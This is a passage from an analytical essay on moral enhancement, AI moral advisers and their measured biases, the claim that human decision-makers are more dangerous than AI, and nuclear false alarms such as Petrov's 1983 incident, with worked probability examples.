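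Harris noticed a related gap in Persson and Savulescu's original argument. They wanted to eliminate the risk, which they said required moral enhancement for "all of us", but they claimed only that the treatment could reduce malevolence. In a later reply, *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) accused them of retreating from a treatment that would ensure safety to one that would merely improve motivation. Persson and Savulescu had already said in 2011 that they considered moral enhancement necessary but not sufficient to remove the danger. That position is easier to defend, but it relies mostly on other safeguards to remove the danger.

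Gibson compares immoral behaviour to an infection to argue that moral enhancement need not be compulsory. When enough people are immune to a disease, it stops spreading and even the unvaccinated are safer. In the simplest model, if each case would cause *R* others in an unprotected population, the disease dies out once more than 1 − 1/*R* of people are immune. If each act of cruelty inspired two more, enhancing just over half the population would be enough. The idea is promising for behaviour that people copy from one another, such as corruption or mob violence. It offers less protection against a lone scientist with a private grievance, who does not need to copy anyone, and the calculation in the table is about such people. Gibson also assumes that an effective treatment exists and that people agree on what counts as moral improvement.

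### The freedom to do wrong

Harris's best-known objection is about freedom. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argues that there is no virtue in doing what one must. Persson and Savulescu answered that an enhanced person would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do now, and that someone who could never bring herself to torture a child is no less free than someone who is tempted to. They added that if earlier causes fully determine human choices, enhancement only makes those causes produce better choices. If earlier causes do not fully determine choices, no treatment can either, so people would keep some freedom to do wrong. In that case, however, some of the danger would also remain.

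In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) also defend a thought experiment called the God Machine, an imaginary computer that monitors everyone's thoughts. If someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine changes their mind without their noticing, but it ignores lesser wrongs such as petty theft. They argue that people who never form such an intention act as freely as before. They say a man who chooses to stay in a room stays there freely even if the door is locked and he doesn't know it.

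Harris replied that a hidden restriction still takes away a freedom. If a government secretly cancels a woman's passport, she is less free even if she never tries to travel. Sparrow (2013), in *Better living through chemistry*, objects that people are unfree when someone else could interfere with them at will, so those who control the machine dominate everyone, including the people whose decisions it never changes.

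Persson and Savulescu concede that the God Machine is not moral enhancement, since it blocks bad acts without improving anyone's motives. It is closer to replacement, because a machine can override some human decisions. They argue in its defense that the freedom to commit atrocities is worth very little compared with the victims' suffering. Harris has written that he would not wish to sacrifice freedom for survival, though he admits he might lack the courage to make that choice. According to Gibson, Vojin Rakić goes further and holds that compulsory enhancement would itself be a kind of Ultimate Harm because it would destroy something essential to being human. No experiment could settle this part of the dispute. But it mostly concerns compulsion and control, so much of it would not apply to a voluntary treatment that strengthened people's existing moral motives.

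### What a treatment could change

Persson and Savulescu admitted in 2008 that biomedical moral enhancement was possible "only to a very small extent", and in 2011 that it might well arrive too late. They argue that it is possible at all by citing evidence that altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis. This includes evidence that identical twins have a very similar sense of justice, and research suggesting that women on average have more empathy than men. They propose that biomedical methods could make men in general more like women in empathy and aggression.

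The nuclear surveys by Slovic and Post are a problem for that proposal, because concern for the troops seemed to make women more willing than men to approve a strike. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, a 2017 review of attempts to alter moral behaviour with devices placed outside the skull, similarly warns that more empathy might improve behaviour towards one's own group but lead to harsher retaliation against outsiders. It concludes that such methods are likely to enhance only specific capacities.

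Persson and Savulescu partly answer this objection. They count both altruism and a sense of justice as core moral motives, and in 2016 they agreed that people often sympathize with suffering they can see at the expense of distant suffering. They want people to feel more sympathy when there is good reason for it, and they accept that this also requires sound judgement. This makes the treatment more attractive but harder to invent, because it would have to widen people's concern as well as strengthen it.

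Harris thinks moral improvement would come mostly from better reasoning. He argues that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, and that education, law and public disapproval have greatly reduced racism over the past century without drugs. Persson and Savulescu doubt that the change is very deep, and cite the mass killings in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. They add that people often know what is right but fail to do it, and that better reasoning is unlikely to cure a lack of motivation.

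Harris also stresses dangers that don't involve malice. He quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have its global village idiots, and that just one could be too many. Harris argues that cognitive enhancement might reduce such incompetence and could speed up work on vaccines and ways of deflecting asteroids, so delaying it would lead to deaths. Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence is dangerous and deny that they want to halt cognitive enhancement. They would pursue both cognitive and moral enhancement, since moral enhancement depends on further scientific progress. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue against any delay because holding back cognitive enhancement would also hold back moral enhancement.

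### Institutions as moral enhancement

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people tend to develop narrow, hostile moralities in harsh conditions like those many early humans faced, including infectious disease, scarcity and violent neighbours. Where institutions have removed those threats, people can develop a more inclusive morality. Buchanan and Powell therefore dispute the idea that evolution limited human concern to a group the size of a tribe. The abolition of slavery and the spread of human rights happened far too quickly for genetic change to explain them. If Buchanan and Powell are right, public health, secure food supplies and the rule of law are already forms of moral enhancement.

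Persson and Savulescu's earlier remarks can be read as a reply, though not a decisive one. They had argued that hatred of outsiders often survives behind a façade of tolerance and breaks out when resources become scarce. That fits Buchanan and Powell's theory at least as well as Persson and Savulescu's, because scarcity is one of the conditions that Buchanan and Powell expect to narrow people's concern. Persson and Savulescu also observed that moral education has achieved little compared with technology since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates. The comparison is hard to assess without a common measure, and it leaves out the institutions that Buchanan and Powell credit with much of the progress.

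If the institutional account is right, the moral gains of peacetime might disappear in a crisis, when they are most needed, because a war scare recreates the sense of threat that makes people hostile to outsiders. Better institutions also make populations less violent overall but may not reach every dangerous individual. Even so, institutions have a clear advantage over a moral enhancement drug, because they have already produced moral change and nobody has invented such a drug.

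### Flawed people designing the remedy

Anyone who designs a treatment to improve people's morals will have the same moral defects as everyone else. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable* (2014) describes the resulting dilemma, which philosophers call the bootstrapping problem. If people write the rules for a worldwide programme before anyone has been treated, the rules will reflect their moral failings, but if they treat people first, they will have no rules to guide them.

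Savulescu and Persson accept that flawed people would have to develop and choose the treatments, and that someone might misuse them. They reply that people can improve morally, and that the situation is desperate enough to justify investigating every possibility. This reply is a better defence of research than of a compulsory programme, in which one mistake could affect everyone.

Flawed people can sometimes improve themselves in stages. Suppose each generation of designers leaves the next with *k* times its own moral error. If *k* is 0.8, about a third of the original error remains after five generations, but if *k* is 1.2, the error grows to about two and a half times the original. To tell which was happening, the designers would have to rely on the judgement they were trying to repair.

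Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, discuss the difficulty of checking the results of moral enhancement. A treatment might make people too empathetic, or too ready to judge every act by its total benefits, without their noticing. Giubilini and Savulescu point out that moral education also has to rely on existing moral standards. But education is slower, and families and schools teach different things, so people have more chance to compare the results and change course.

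The God Machine would make such corrections especially difficult. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review which acts the machine prevents, but they would have the machine stop the assembly from ever permitting the killing or torture of innocent people. They would also permanently bar the machine from preventing certain other acts. A vote could not correct any mistake the first designers made in these permanent rules.

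### Advice instead of treatment

In a 2015 book chapter, Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed a "moral AI" that would monitor influences on a person's judgement, point out biases and give advice based on the person's own values. Giubilini and Savulescu developed the idea into an "artificial moral advisor". They observe that people often fall short of their own standards. Someone who cares about animals may buy eggs from a farm that treats its hens badly because they have no time in the supermarket to investigate every farm, and someone who opposes violence may become aggressive when their blood sugar is low.

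Their model for the adviser is the "ideal observer" of the philosopher Roderick Firth, an imaginary judge who knows every relevant fact and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Firth's observer would give everyone the same verdict, but the artificial adviser would take its principles from the user and give recommendations of the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". It could work out those principles by asking the user to judge a series of cases. Other versions could come with preset principles, such as those of Catholics or of utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on overall welfare.

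Giubilini and Savulescu expect some of the advice to be unwelcome and think that could be useful. Suppose a user who claims to care equally about everyone learns that he ought to give half his income to charity. He might decide to give a third, or conclude that he doesn't hold that principle after all. He would be working towards what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, adjusting his principles and judgements until they fit together. Giubilini and Savulescu admit that this only slightly eases the bootstrapping problem, because the user still judges the advice by the standards that produced it. But he can reject a recommendation much more easily than he can reverse a change to his brain.

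Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected that a person who only receives verdicts may learn little. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), they proposed a system that would question its user as Socrates did. It would supply facts, clarify concepts and test the logic of an argument, but the user would reach the conclusion. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) reports that some researchers similarly want advisers to help people reflect, because they think moral values change with culture and experience.

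### Three advisers and one quarantine

Giubilini and Savulescu mention that plague outbreaks in India and Zaire in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which caused more illness and death, did not. Suppose a health minister must decide tonight whether soldiers should seal off a district of 50,000 people after several cases of plague.

Savulescu and Maslen's moral AI would monitor the minister as well as the outbreak. It might warn her that she is exhausted, and that people tend to react more strongly to a sudden, unfamiliar disease than to a common one that kills more people. It would then advise her according to the values she had given it.

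The artificial moral adviser would collect data on the outbreak, predict the effects of each option and rank them. Suppose it predicts that sealing off the district for 14 days would save 40 lives, while testing residents and isolating 2,000 of them for 14 days would save 34. Sealing off the district would save six more lives but impose 672,000 more days of confinement, or 112,000 for each extra life. The adviser would rank testing first if the minister would accept at most 100,000 days of confinement to save a life, and the quarantine first if she would accept 150,000. It could estimate the confinement needed to save each extra life, but she or its designers would have to judge how much confinement saving a life justifies.

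Lara and Deckers's assistant would question the minister's reasoning without ranking her options. It might ask why she thinks soldiers are necessary, correct a mistaken belief about how plague spreads, and ask whether she would accept the same treatment for her own neighbourhood. Once she had decided, it could suggest how to carry out the decision. This approach would probably teach her the most but take the longest. She might have time for such a conversation if she had one night to decide, but an officer with ten minutes would not.

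All three systems could help a well-meaning person who lacks time or information. They would do much less to correct narrow concern, because an adviser that adopts its user's values would help a ruthless nationalist act on those values more consistently. Giubilini and Savulescu would therefore have moral experts set basic limits on its advice. Their example is an adviser that never recommends killing or stealing, and they accept that users would have to know it could not advise on when to kill. This limit would matter little to most shoppers, but a leader deciding whether to answer an attack with nuclear weapons would need that advice. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that later software could recognise justified exceptions, but its designers would then have to decide which killings were justified, which would bring back the bootstrapping problem.

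People could also refuse to use the adviser. In the earlier example, the few people who wanted to cause a disaster would have little reason to consult it, so it could not replace the compulsory treatment that Persson and Savulescu first had in mind. The adviser is better suited to the biased leaders Kahneman and Renshon describe, who want to avoid a disastrous war but may start one by mistake.

Some philosophers doubt that following good advice improves anyone. *Rage against the authority machines* (2024) adopts a definition of moral enhancement that requires better motives, so merely obeying a machine doesn't count. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) quotes, similarly argues that it is easier to act as if AI had made one cleverer than to become cleverer. The difference matters less than it may seem for preventing a catastrophe, since a leader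 can avoid a war by following a machine's advice without becoming a better or cleverer person. It becomes important when the machine is unavailable or wrong.

### How language models judge dilemmas

When Giubilini and Savulescu wrote, they could point only to simple tools, such as a phone app that finds restaurants serving vegetarian food or humanely raised meat. Large language models, AI systems trained on text to generate text, can now discuss almost any moral question. Researchers can test whether their advice is consistent and unbiased.

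*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, compared several models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When breaking a moral rule would produce the better overall result, the models usually favoured inaction. They showed a stronger omission bias than the people, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than similar or greater harm caused by doing nothing.

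A second study, with 474 participants, found the same bias. It also found that most of the models, unlike people, tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, so a change of wording could reverse the advice. Such a model might say no if the minister asked whether to seal off the district, and no again if she asked whether to leave it open. Both biases also appeared in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

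The researchers then compared models before and after fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The results suggested that the biases likely came from fine-tuning. This is partly encouraging, because a model's training is easier to change than human nature. But it also means that a company's choices about how a chatbot should behave can unintentionally alter its moral advice.

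Whether the models' preference for inaction is a mistake is disputed. Many moral philosophers think that killing is worse than letting die, and utilitarians who disagree cannot prove them wrong by experiment. Savulescu and Persson regard the habit of excusing omissions as one of the evolved attitudes that prevent people from solving problems such as climate change. By their standards, the models were worse than people in the very respect they hoped technology would improve. Reversing advice because the wording has changed is harder to defend, since it is an error on any moral theory.

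In a potential global catastrophe, a preference for inaction might lead a model to advise restraint if a leader asked whether to launch an attack, but delay if safety required closing a laboratory or evacuating a city. The results come from models available in 2024, so they are weak evidence about the size of these biases in current systems. They do show that a model can be more altruistic than most people and still give unreliable advice.

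*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) suggests that machines could apply Kant's principles more faithfully than people because they have no personal desires or self-interest. Those principles require treating people as ends in themselves and following only rules that could apply to everyone. The "no" bias suggests that a lack of self-interest is not enough to ensure this, since a model can be inconsistent even with nothing to gain.

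*Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) proposes another approach, which is to combine several models. As with a group of human advisers, this will not remove a bias that all the models share, and similar training may have given them several. If millions of people relied on such models, they would share the same bias too. A simpler remedy for the wording problem is software that asks the model each question in both forms and withholds the advice if the answers conflict.

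## The claim that humans are more dangerous than AI

In *If you worry about humanity, you should be more scared of humans*, Cerf, a neuroscientist at Columbia Business School, and Waytz, a professor of management at Northwestern University, argue that human decision-making is a far bigger threat than AI, and that AI is the best tool for reducing it. Their argument builds on the idea that unreliable advice from a machine may still be worth having if people would judge even worse without it. The essay appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2023, after one public statement called for a pause in AI research and another compared the threat from AI to that from nuclear weapons. Cerf and Waytz replied that such warnings distract people from the danger of human decisions.

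They accept that AI could become an imminent danger, but they worry that people have limited attention, so more concern about one threat means less about others. For decisions on matters such as nuclear war and pandemics, they want people to work with AI, a form of augmentation. They go further on hiring and lending, calling the idea that humans should stay in charge "at best, questionable".

### The standard of comparison

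Cerf and Waytz think people should judge AI by whether it performs a task better than a person, though they often ask whether it performs perfectly. They cite research in which managers rejected biased algorithms in favour of more biased humans. If an algorithm wrongly turns down 10 good applicants in every 100 and a manager turns down 20, a company that rejects the algorithm because it is imperfect will treat ten more applicants in every 100 unfairly.

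This is a sensible standard, but it leaves open how to measure "better". If a person makes ten mistakes in 100 decisions and each mistake kills one person, ten people die. If a machine makes five mistakes in the same 100 decisions and each kills three people, 15 die. A lower error rate is not enough if the machine's rarer mistakes could be much worse.

The claim also depends on which humans AI is compared with. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes the use of a nuclear weapon as the intended result of a complex process, though people often picture a single decision by a head of state. Leaders might have only minutes in some situations, but days or weeks in others. When they have more time, the fair comparison is between an AI system and a leader with advisers, intelligence reports and the chance to wait for more information.

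### What the four main examples support

The first example is false news. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) studied 126,000 stories that millions of people shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. They found that false stories spread faster than true ones, and attributed the difference to humans rather than bots. This is good evidence about who passed on false news in those years, but little evidence about today's language models, which can write false stories in bulk. If people prefer to share falsehoods, a machine that produces more of them becomes more dangerous, so the finding can't show whether humans or AI are the bigger threat.

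Slovic and Lin (2026) make a similar point in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the same magazine. They warn that existing AI systems could amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. On this view, human weakness is a reason to worry more about AI.

The bail study is stronger evidence for Cerf and Waytz, because it compares a machine with people who make the same decision. They report that Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that, in choosing which defendants to release before trial, algorithms could protect the public better than judges and with less racial bias. If an algorithm would have released someone whom the judge jailed, researchers can't observe whether that person would have committed a crime on bail, so they have to estimate it from the behaviour of similar defendants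 who were released. But courts release many defendants, and researchers can soon see what most of them did.

The health-score study supports a different claim, that people can repair a biased algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined an algorithm that UnitedHealth used to score patients' health risks. It measured illness by the cost of care, and society spends less on Black patients. If two patients are equally ill but one receives $10,000 of care and the other $8,000, such an algorithm will rate the second as 20 per cent less ill. Once the researchers found the problem, they could easily make the scores relatively unbiased by changing the measure. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers, concluded that "biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people".

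That is an advantage, but it doesn't mean that an algorithm starts out less biased than a person. Cerf and Waytz themselves describe an Amazon recruiting tool that learned from ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and marked women down. The health researchers could also check the scores against other evidence of illness, but nobody has a comparable record of correct decisions about nuclear war that could reveal a hidden bias in a military adviser.

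As their fourth example, Cerf and Waytz say that senior leaders in wargames involving weapons of mass destruction showed an alarming tendency to start catastrophic attacks. They cite a Financial Times article rather than a research paper. The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation by Weiner and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg, is a well-documented experiment on the same question. Each participant plays a president who has 15 minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security reports that the participants in the 2021 study were Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington, so few, if any, had experience of leading a country.

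Kütt told the Guardian, in an article that the International Society for Presence Research reposted as *'15 minutes to save the world'*, that most people chose to escalate and very few chose not to respond. The great majority picked one of the three options the simulation offered. The options offered may have influenced their decisions, as they did in Weiner's experiment with different lists. In a 2024 summary for Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt wrote that their results cast doubt on whether any president would respond rationally to an incoming strike.

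Weiner and Kütt (2025) have since deposited their transcripts in a public archive, but the entry lists no related publication. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic (2026) still listed as a manuscript a paper he wrote with Weiner, Kütt and others on how the available options affect nuclear decisions. The simulation gives some reason to fear hurried human decisions, but it can't show that a machine would do better, because Weiner and Kütt describe no AI that faced the same crisis.

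Some of the essay's shorter examples are weaker. Cerf and Waytz credit AI with correcting wrongful convictions based on false identification, but the headline of the article they cite is about a Detroit police chief's statement that facial recognition software misidentifies people 96 per cent of the time.

### "In nearly all scenarios"

The essay's boldest claim is that its authors' own exploration of AI in critical decisions has shown AI to be superior to humans "in nearly all scenarios". The essay gives no data or citation to support this, so readers can't tell how many scenarios there were, what kind of AI made the choices or how anyone decided which choices were right.

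Cerf and Waytz add only that in most cases the AI made a choice that people rejected at first but accepted after more thought. The result would be interesting if people reconsidered without knowing what the AI had chosen. If they did know, the AI may have persuaded them. Even if they did not, the fact that they later came to the same choice would not prove it correct, and the result would also suggest that giving people more time is a simpler remedy.

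Cerf's other published work does not appear to fill the gap. Deccan Herald's *Nuclear war could end the world* reports that the research he had produced for a project on nuclear launch procedures did not deal directly with nuclear weapons. In one study, participants took more risks when they pretended to be merchants buying unidentified fruit of unknown value. Cerf considers this relevant because a president may also be unsure whether a missile is in the air, or why someone launched it. Another study found that people became more concerned about global warming after betting on climate outcomes.

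Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, rejected the leap from such experiments to "giving advice on the fate of the world". Slovic thought researchers had to keep moving between the laboratory and the outside world. Cerf had further papers in progress at the time, but Columbia Business School's *Moran Cerf*, a profile page, listed no study of nuclear decisions in June 2026. The page also omits the Bulletin essay, so its list is incomplete and a relevant paper could exist. Without such a paper, the claim about "nearly all scenarios" rests only on the authors' assertion.

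### A leader's digital twin

If people often decide better after reflection, a machine might be able to supply that reflection in advance. Cerf is investigating a "digital twin" for leaders that would help with critical decisions about nuclear weapons and climate change. He and Waytz describe it as a composed, machine-based tool that reproduces a decision-maker's thinking "under minimally biased conditions".

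The essay doesn't explain how to build the twin. Developers could plausibly record how a president reasons through many imaginary crises when she is rested and has plenty of time, then train a model to predict her conclusions. In a real crisis, staff would give the model the latest information, and it would show her what she would probably have decided in calmer circumstances. This could take seconds, so the twin would suit a ten-minute decision better than an assistant that has to question her at length.

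Suppose a warning of an attack has a 30 per cent chance of being genuine. The president is suspicious and would put the chance at 40 per cent even when calm. Fear and haste raise her estimate to 60 per cent. A perfect twin would estimate 40 per cent, which removes the effect of the crisis but keeps her usual suspicion. An imperfect twin might estimate 65 per cent, which is worse than her own estimate. Like an adviser that adopts its user's values, the twin would do little to correct narrow concern.

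The accuracy of a president's digital twin would be hard to check. Columbia Business School describes digital-twin personas as one way to use AI in business research, where a company can compare a simulated customer's choices with what real customers buy. A president has usually made no nuclear decisions to compare with the twin's. Her answers in rehearsals might also differ from what she would sensibly decide in a real war, when she would know things the rehearsals had not included.

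A frightened president might trust the twin too readily because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. An enemy who stole a copy could test thousands of threats on it to find the one most likely to make her give in.

*Technological complexity and risk reduction* (Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term differently, for a virtual model of the whole setting in which leaders make nuclear decisions. Leaders would use it to rehearse crises and test their procedures. The European Leadership Network, which published the policy brief, tested a prototype with experts between October 2024 and February 2025. A rehearsal tool is less risky than a copy of a leader's mind, because users have time to question its results before a crisis begins.

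### Who has had the power to do harm

Cerf and Waytz say that humans are more likely than machines to start a nuclear war, and much of their evidence is harm that people have already done. But people have done most of the harm partly because they have made most of the decisions. They note, for example, that human error causes 98 per cent of traffic accidents. If machines drove 1 per cent of the miles and caused the other 2 per cent of accidents, they would have about twice as many accidents per mile as people.

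A tally of harm also leaves out the disasters that people prevented. According to RTVI's Russian-language report *Американский Think Tank*, the political scientist Nathan Orlando argues that human judgement has repeatedly averted nuclear catastrophe when warning systems were wrong.

The best reply is that who holds power matters when deciding what to fix first. People control nuclear weapons today, so better human decisions would reduce the present danger whether or not machines would be worse in the same position. Cerf and Waytz also offer some direct comparisons of machines and people, including the bail study. This reply supports using AI to help leaders, if the help works, but gives no reason to replace them with AI.

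### From bail hearings to unique crises

The direct comparisons come mostly from decisions that people make repeatedly. Doctors can find out whether a scan showed a tumour, and courts can find out whether a defendant came back for trial. Nuclear crises are rare and differ from one another. If a leader decides against a strike and no war follows, nobody can be sure what would have happened after a strike.

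A small number of tests can miss a serious flaw. If an AI system would give disastrous advice in one per cent of crises, there is an 82 per cent chance that it would give none in 20 independent test crises. Testers would need 299 crises to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing such advice at least once. Simulations could supply that many, and researchers have already put language models in nuclear wargames, but the designers have to decide how the enemy would react. A system could therefore learn to win in the simulation and still misjudge a real opponent.

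Time pressure makes an AI's mistakes harder to catch. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that people may have neither the time nor the information to challenge a wrong decision by a neural network, whose reasoning is hard to understand. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) reports that speakers at a workshop on AI and nuclear weapons were more concerned about results that supported a rapid decision and that nobody could check than about results that people had time to check.

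Supporters of AI can fairly answer that human leaders lack practice too. A president who has never faced a nuclear attack has no record of success to compare with the machine's. Some parts of the job, such as telling a missile from a satellite launch, also recur often enough to test, which is a good argument for using AI on them. But those tests don't show whether either the machine or the president can be trusted with the final decision, so extra time and a way to reverse mistakes are very valuable.

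### When every copy makes the same mistake

A single AI system could advise many governments, and all its copies might fail in the same way. Suppose two rival countries face an ambiguous event, and each country's human staff has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for an attack. An AI system used by both has only a 5 per cent chance of making this mistake, but if it does, it misleads both countries.

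| What it takes to start a war | Risk with separate human staffs | Risk with the shared AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries must misread the event | 1% | 5% |
| One country's mistake is enough | 19% | 5% |

When a catastrophe requires both countries to make the mistake, the shared AI system is five times as dangerous as the people, although it is wrong half as often, because one side's good judgement can no longer make up for the other's error. When a single mistake is enough, as it might be if one country launches first out of fear, the shared system is much safer. The objection is therefore strongest where safety depends on several people checking one another.

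Human errors are not fully independent either, since people share many biases. Cerf and Waytz could also cite the health-score study and reply that engineers can correct every copy of a system at once, whereas nobody can retrain every general that quickly. But engineers can correct an error only after someone notices it. Researchers found the health-score error in the records of past patients, while the first clear sign of an error in a system controlling nuclear weapons might be a war.

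### Remedies that need no AI

Cerf's own proposals for nuclear launch procedures weaken the argument that only AI would suffice. Deccan Herald reports that he wants presidents to have more time and worries that advisers hesitate to contradict a president who speaks first. He has also suggested scanning presidents' brains to learn, for instance, whether they decide better in the morning or the evening. Marginal Revolution's *Protecting against nuclear war* (2023) quotes a proposal to appoint one member of the team to oppose the consensus. Cerf's group mainly recommends requiring at least one person besides the president to approve a nuclear strike.

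Requiring a second official to approve a strike could greatly reduce the risk of a mistaken one. Suppose a president would wrongly order a strike in 5 per cent of false alarms, and advice from an AI system would reduce this to 2 per cent. If a second official would wrongly approve only one in five of the president's mistaken orders, requiring that approval without using the AI would reduce the figure to 1 per cent. Using both might reduce it further. The AI would do better than an unaided human, but the approval rule is much simpler and would reduce the risk more.

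The second official would need real independence and the power to refuse, and the rule could delay a response to a genuine attack. The delay matters least when no attack has begun. Post, the former nuclear strike adviser, told the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* that sole presidential authority has little benefit when time is not critical, and that procedures could at least require a president to consult a wide range of advisers before using nuclear weapons first.

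## Nuclear false alarms and automatic retaliation

A warning of incoming missiles makes time seem critical even when the warning is false. Some American strategists want a machine to take over at that point because people may be too slow to respond. Their critics answer that people have had to correct the machines, and usually cite a Soviet false alarm in September 1983.

### The alarm at Serpukhov-15

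Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, was on duty that night at Serpukhov-15, a secret command centre near Moscow. A computer there analysed data from satellites that watched American missile fields for launches. The system was meant to give Soviet leaders a few extra minutes to decide whether to respond (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*). Petrov was the first person to interpret its warnings. The Soviet Union expected an American attack that year, according to History Revealed's *The Soviet soldier who saved the world*. On 1 September its forces had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

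Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a siren went off and the word "launch" appeared on a large red screen. Petrov told the BBC that he "just sat there for a few seconds" (WGBH, *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77*, 2017). The computer reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov's job was to alert his superiors (Sweeney, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, 2022).

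Petrov decided that the alarm was false. His main reason, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that the United States would have started a nuclear war with a barrage of missiles to cripple the Soviet Union, and five were far too few. He also distrusted the satellites, which were new and prone to errors. Ground-based radar, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing unusual, though it would have detected real missiles only some minutes after the satellites did.

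Accounts differ on whether Petrov reported the warning. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States* says he decided not to, but Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, writes that he reported it as a false alarm. According to Bailey, in *Stanislav Petrov*, the satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from cloud tops for the heat of missile launches.

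Petrov was right that the alarm was false, but his main reason was an assumption that an American first strike would involve many missiles. An enemy who wanted to kill the Soviet leadership before it could give orders might have started with a handful.

### What an alarm is worth

Petrov's doubts were also reasonable as a matter of probability. Suppose that the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, that the satellites would detect 99 per cent of attacks, and that they raise a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 nights without one. In 100 million such nights there would be 1,000 attacks, and 990 of them would set off the alarm. The other 99,999,000 nights would produce about 100,000 false alarms. The chance that an alarm means an attack is therefore

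0.99 × 0.00001 / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1 per cent. The detector is very accurate, but attacks are so rare that false alarms greatly outnumber real ones.

The result depends heavily on the initial estimate of the chance of an attack and on whether anyone waits for a second source. The table assumes that radar is as accurate as the satellites and that its errors are independent of theirs. In the crisis column, the initial estimate is 1 in 1,000.

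| Evidence | Chance of a real attack, quiet period | Chance of a real attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm alone | 1% | 50% |
| Satellite alarm, but radar shows nothing | 0.01% | 1% |
| Satellite alarm, and radar confirms it | 91% | 99.9% |

Waiting a few minutes can therefore make a very uncertain warning fairly clear. Reports of four more launches from the same satellites add much less information, because whatever caused a false first report could easily cause the others.

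A computer can do this arithmetic faultlessly, but someone has to supply the starting estimate, which nobody can measure. A leader with the hawkish biases that Kahneman and Renshon describe would set that estimate too high and believe too many alarms. Programmers who shared those biases could build the same mistake into a machine. Programmers would also have to anticipate every consideration that might matter, such as the small number of missiles that made Petrov suspicious.

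### Two decisions in October 1962

Human judgement both increased and limited the danger of the Cuban missile crisis on 27 October 1962. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's authorisation, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. They could not reach their commander, feared that the plane had photographed their positions, and gave the order themselves. American officials had earlier agreed to respond to such an attack by bombing the anti-aircraft site responsible, but President Kennedy decided to wait.

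The same day, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its crew was out of contact with Moscow and could not tell whether war had begun. According to Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, helped talk him out of it, and B-59 surfaced. Other Soviet submariners have questioned whether Savitsky came so close to firing.

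On both occasions, frightened officers with poor information could act without permission from Moscow. A machine programmed to shoot at intruding aircraft would have fired on the U-2 too. Locks that required a code from Moscow could have stopped officers from firing either weapon without approval, without any AI. On B-59, if Orlov's account is right, a second officer with enough standing to disagree prevented the launch.

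### What near misses can show

People disagree about whether these episodes ended without nuclear war because the world was lucky or because its safeguards worked. Counting the episodes doesn't show which explanation is right. If historians agreed that there had been ten serious near misses since 1945, none of which led to war, the chance of war in each could still have been as high as about 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At ten near misses in 81 years, that would allow a yearly risk of up to 3.2 per cent, only slightly below the 3.6 per cent limit that comes from counting the years without nuclear use.

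A near miss is more informative when historians can work out what else would have had to go wrong for war to start. If Petrov had reported the alarm as genuine, his superiors, the radar operators and the political leadership might still have stopped a launch. *Stanislav Petrov*, a Wikipedia article copied to a veterans' forum, reports that Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that nuclear retaliation requires confirmation from several sources. If three safeguards remained in each of the ten near misses, and each safeguard had an independent 20 per cent chance of failing, the chance of war would be 0.8 per cent per near miss and about 0.1 per cent per year.

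But fear can make several safeguards fail together. If one safeguard's failure raised the chance of failure to 60 per cent for each of the next two, the risk per near miss would be 7.2 per cent, and the yearly risk about 0.9 per cent. Governments also keep many incidents secret, so the number of near misses is unknown. And an all-out nuclear war might have left nobody to count them, so anyone alive to read the record would be likely to find no such war in it even if the risk had been high.

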